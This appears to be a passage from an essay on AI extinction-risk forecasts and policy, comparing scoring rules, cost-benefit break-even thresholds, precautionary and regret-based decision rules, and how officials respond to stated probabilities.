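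AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accuses *AI as Normal Technology* of assuming that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. In early March 2020, some commentators extrapolated the spread of COVID-19, while others thought a disastrous pandemic was unlikely because the world seldom changes so quickly. AI Futures Project argues that governments should have acted on their best guess. A probability well below half can also justify action, and *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that even a 10% chance of such a pandemic deserved an alarming headline.

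AI Futures Project adds that estimates of nuclear war are also subjective. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, much narrower than the hundredfold gap for AI. But AI Futures Project also cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war differed tenfold.

Since then, the two sides have kept their views about probabilities but agreed on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes the future they consider most typical, without trying to quantify probabilities. They recommend resilience, meaning steps that help society cope with surprises, over limits on who may have powerful AI. AI Futures Project doubts that governments could respond faster if AI spread beyond anyone's control, but calls the pair "maybe 75% allies".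 Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation.

### Keeping accuracy apart from advocacy

Karger and colleagues oppose penalizing underestimates more than overestimates, and want a "firewall" between accuracy and advocacy. Forecasters would give their honest probabilities under a rule that penalizes both errors equally, and policymakers would then weigh the harm each kind of error could do.

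The argument for exaggerating a forecast is that it could save lives. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.9% and officials act only above 1%. If forecasters report the chance honestly, officials will ignore 74 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion, while a small exaggeration might prevent some of them. The catastrophe could happen before officials get better at handling probabilities.

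An asymmetrical rule would change the forecasts a great deal. Let r be the reported probability, and suppose the penalty is w(1 − r)² if the catastrophe happens and r² if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p does best to report

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 10, someone who believes 0.5% should report 4.8%. Officials who know w can recover the 0.5%, which cancels the effect of the asymmetry. Officials who take 4.8% at face value and multiply it by the cost of extinction will count the stakes twice. If officials learn that forecasts are inflated about tenfold, they may ignore anything below 10%, including forecasts that were not inflated.

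The firewall therefore seems the better arrangement, with one possible exception. Forecasters who expect to be paid only half the time after a catastrophe have an incentive to report too low a probability. Setting w to 2 exactly cancels that incentive, so an asymmetrical rule can make forecasters more honest when it corrects for missed payments. It cannot do this for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a reward.

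### When a disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would avert the following number of deaths on average:

| Risk before | Risk after | Expected deaths averted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 820,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 8.2 million |
| 10% | 9% | 82 million |

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he says that reducing the probability by 0.1% would save over eight million expected lives. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, as in the middle row, because cutting a 1% risk by 0.1% of its value would save only 82,000.

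Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the measure costs. Suppose a government would spend up to $1 million to avert one expected death. The measure is then justified if the starting risk is above

cost / (0.1 × 8.2 billion × $1 million), or cost / $820 trillion.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even risk | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 0.0012% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
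| $5 trillion | 0.61% | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| $50 trillion | 6.1% | Reject | Reject | Adopt |

The 2022 tournament's median forecast of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. At either figure, a government should accept the $10 billion measure and reject the $50 trillion one. The $5 trillion measure is worth its cost at the experts' figure but not at the superforecasters'. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as though the risk were below 0.61%, even if it never states a figure.

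The effect of the measure may be just as uncertain as the risk. If it cuts the risk by a hundredth rather than a tenth, all the break-even figures rise tenfold. If it is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by a tenth, it averts no deaths on average, whatever the starting risk. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can therefore disagree about whether to restrict AI. Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to estimate the risk with and without each policy, because the decision depends on the difference between the two estimates.

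The example counts only people alive now. If it also counted everyone who might live in the future, even a tiny probability of extinction could justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational.

### Rules that need less precise probabilities

**Precautionary arguments** use a threshold instead of an exact estimate. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept this. The threshold does not determine how strong the precautions should be, and applying it still requires a judgment that the chance is at least 1%.

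A stricter version gives extinction priority over everything else. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The contributor thinks extinction could be more likely than not. If so, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits might also support a ban. The same rule would be absurd if applied to a one-in-a-billion risk. Precaution can also favour whatever a government already does. If a government spends $10 billion a year watching for asteroids, cutting that budget may look reckless even if the money would save more lives when spent on preventing engineered pandemics.

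**Ranges of probability** are enough to decide the easy cases. If everyone accepts that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, the $10 billion measure passes at both ends. For the others, a government could choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having chosen the alternative. Adopting the $5 trillion measure wastes about $4.2 trillion if the risk is 0.1%, while rejecting it forgoes $77 trillion if the risk is 10%, so the government would adopt it. For the $50 trillion measure, the worst-case regret is $49 trillion for adopting it and $32 trillion for rejecting it, so the government would reject it. But if the range included Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, the regret from rejecting that measure would rise to $770 trillion and the government would adopt it. Under this rule, a government doesn't have to choose a single probability, but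 the most extreme forecaster has a great deal of influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend **measures that help under every estimate**. The policies that they and AI Futures Project both support are plausible examples, since incident reports would be useful even if extinction were impossible. The reader who objected to their essay pointed out that policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. Incident reporting may be a good idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but at 10% it could leave nearly all the danger in place.

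Governments can also start with cheap measures and tighten them as evidence arrives. Karger and colleagues cite simulations in which policymakers could often use short-range forecasts instead of long-range ones with acceptable drawbacks, as long as they could still adjust their decisions. A disaster without warning would not allow them to adjust.

### Do officials respond to probabilities or to explanations?

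People can react in opposite ways to similar estimates. Lina Khan considered her estimate of 15% optimistic, but Hubinger's of over 10% alarmed much of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

A warning without a number can also reach politicians. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Hinton, Altman and Amodei signed in 2023, says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that a speech to the EU parliament echoed the statement. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. Fortune counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over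 safety since 2023, and gives Hubinger's public support as one reason it drew a larger response than the others.

Hubinger's reply combined a probability, a senior position at a leading company and an admission that the company had no plan, so nobody can tell which of these had the effect. Karger and colleagues believe that policymakers want explanations and practical advice, and that bare probabilities "win few hearts and minds". They propose randomised trials that would show some policymakers forecasts arranged in informative conditional trees and others an ordinary collection of questions. They report no results, so their view of what persuades policymakers is still a hypothesis.
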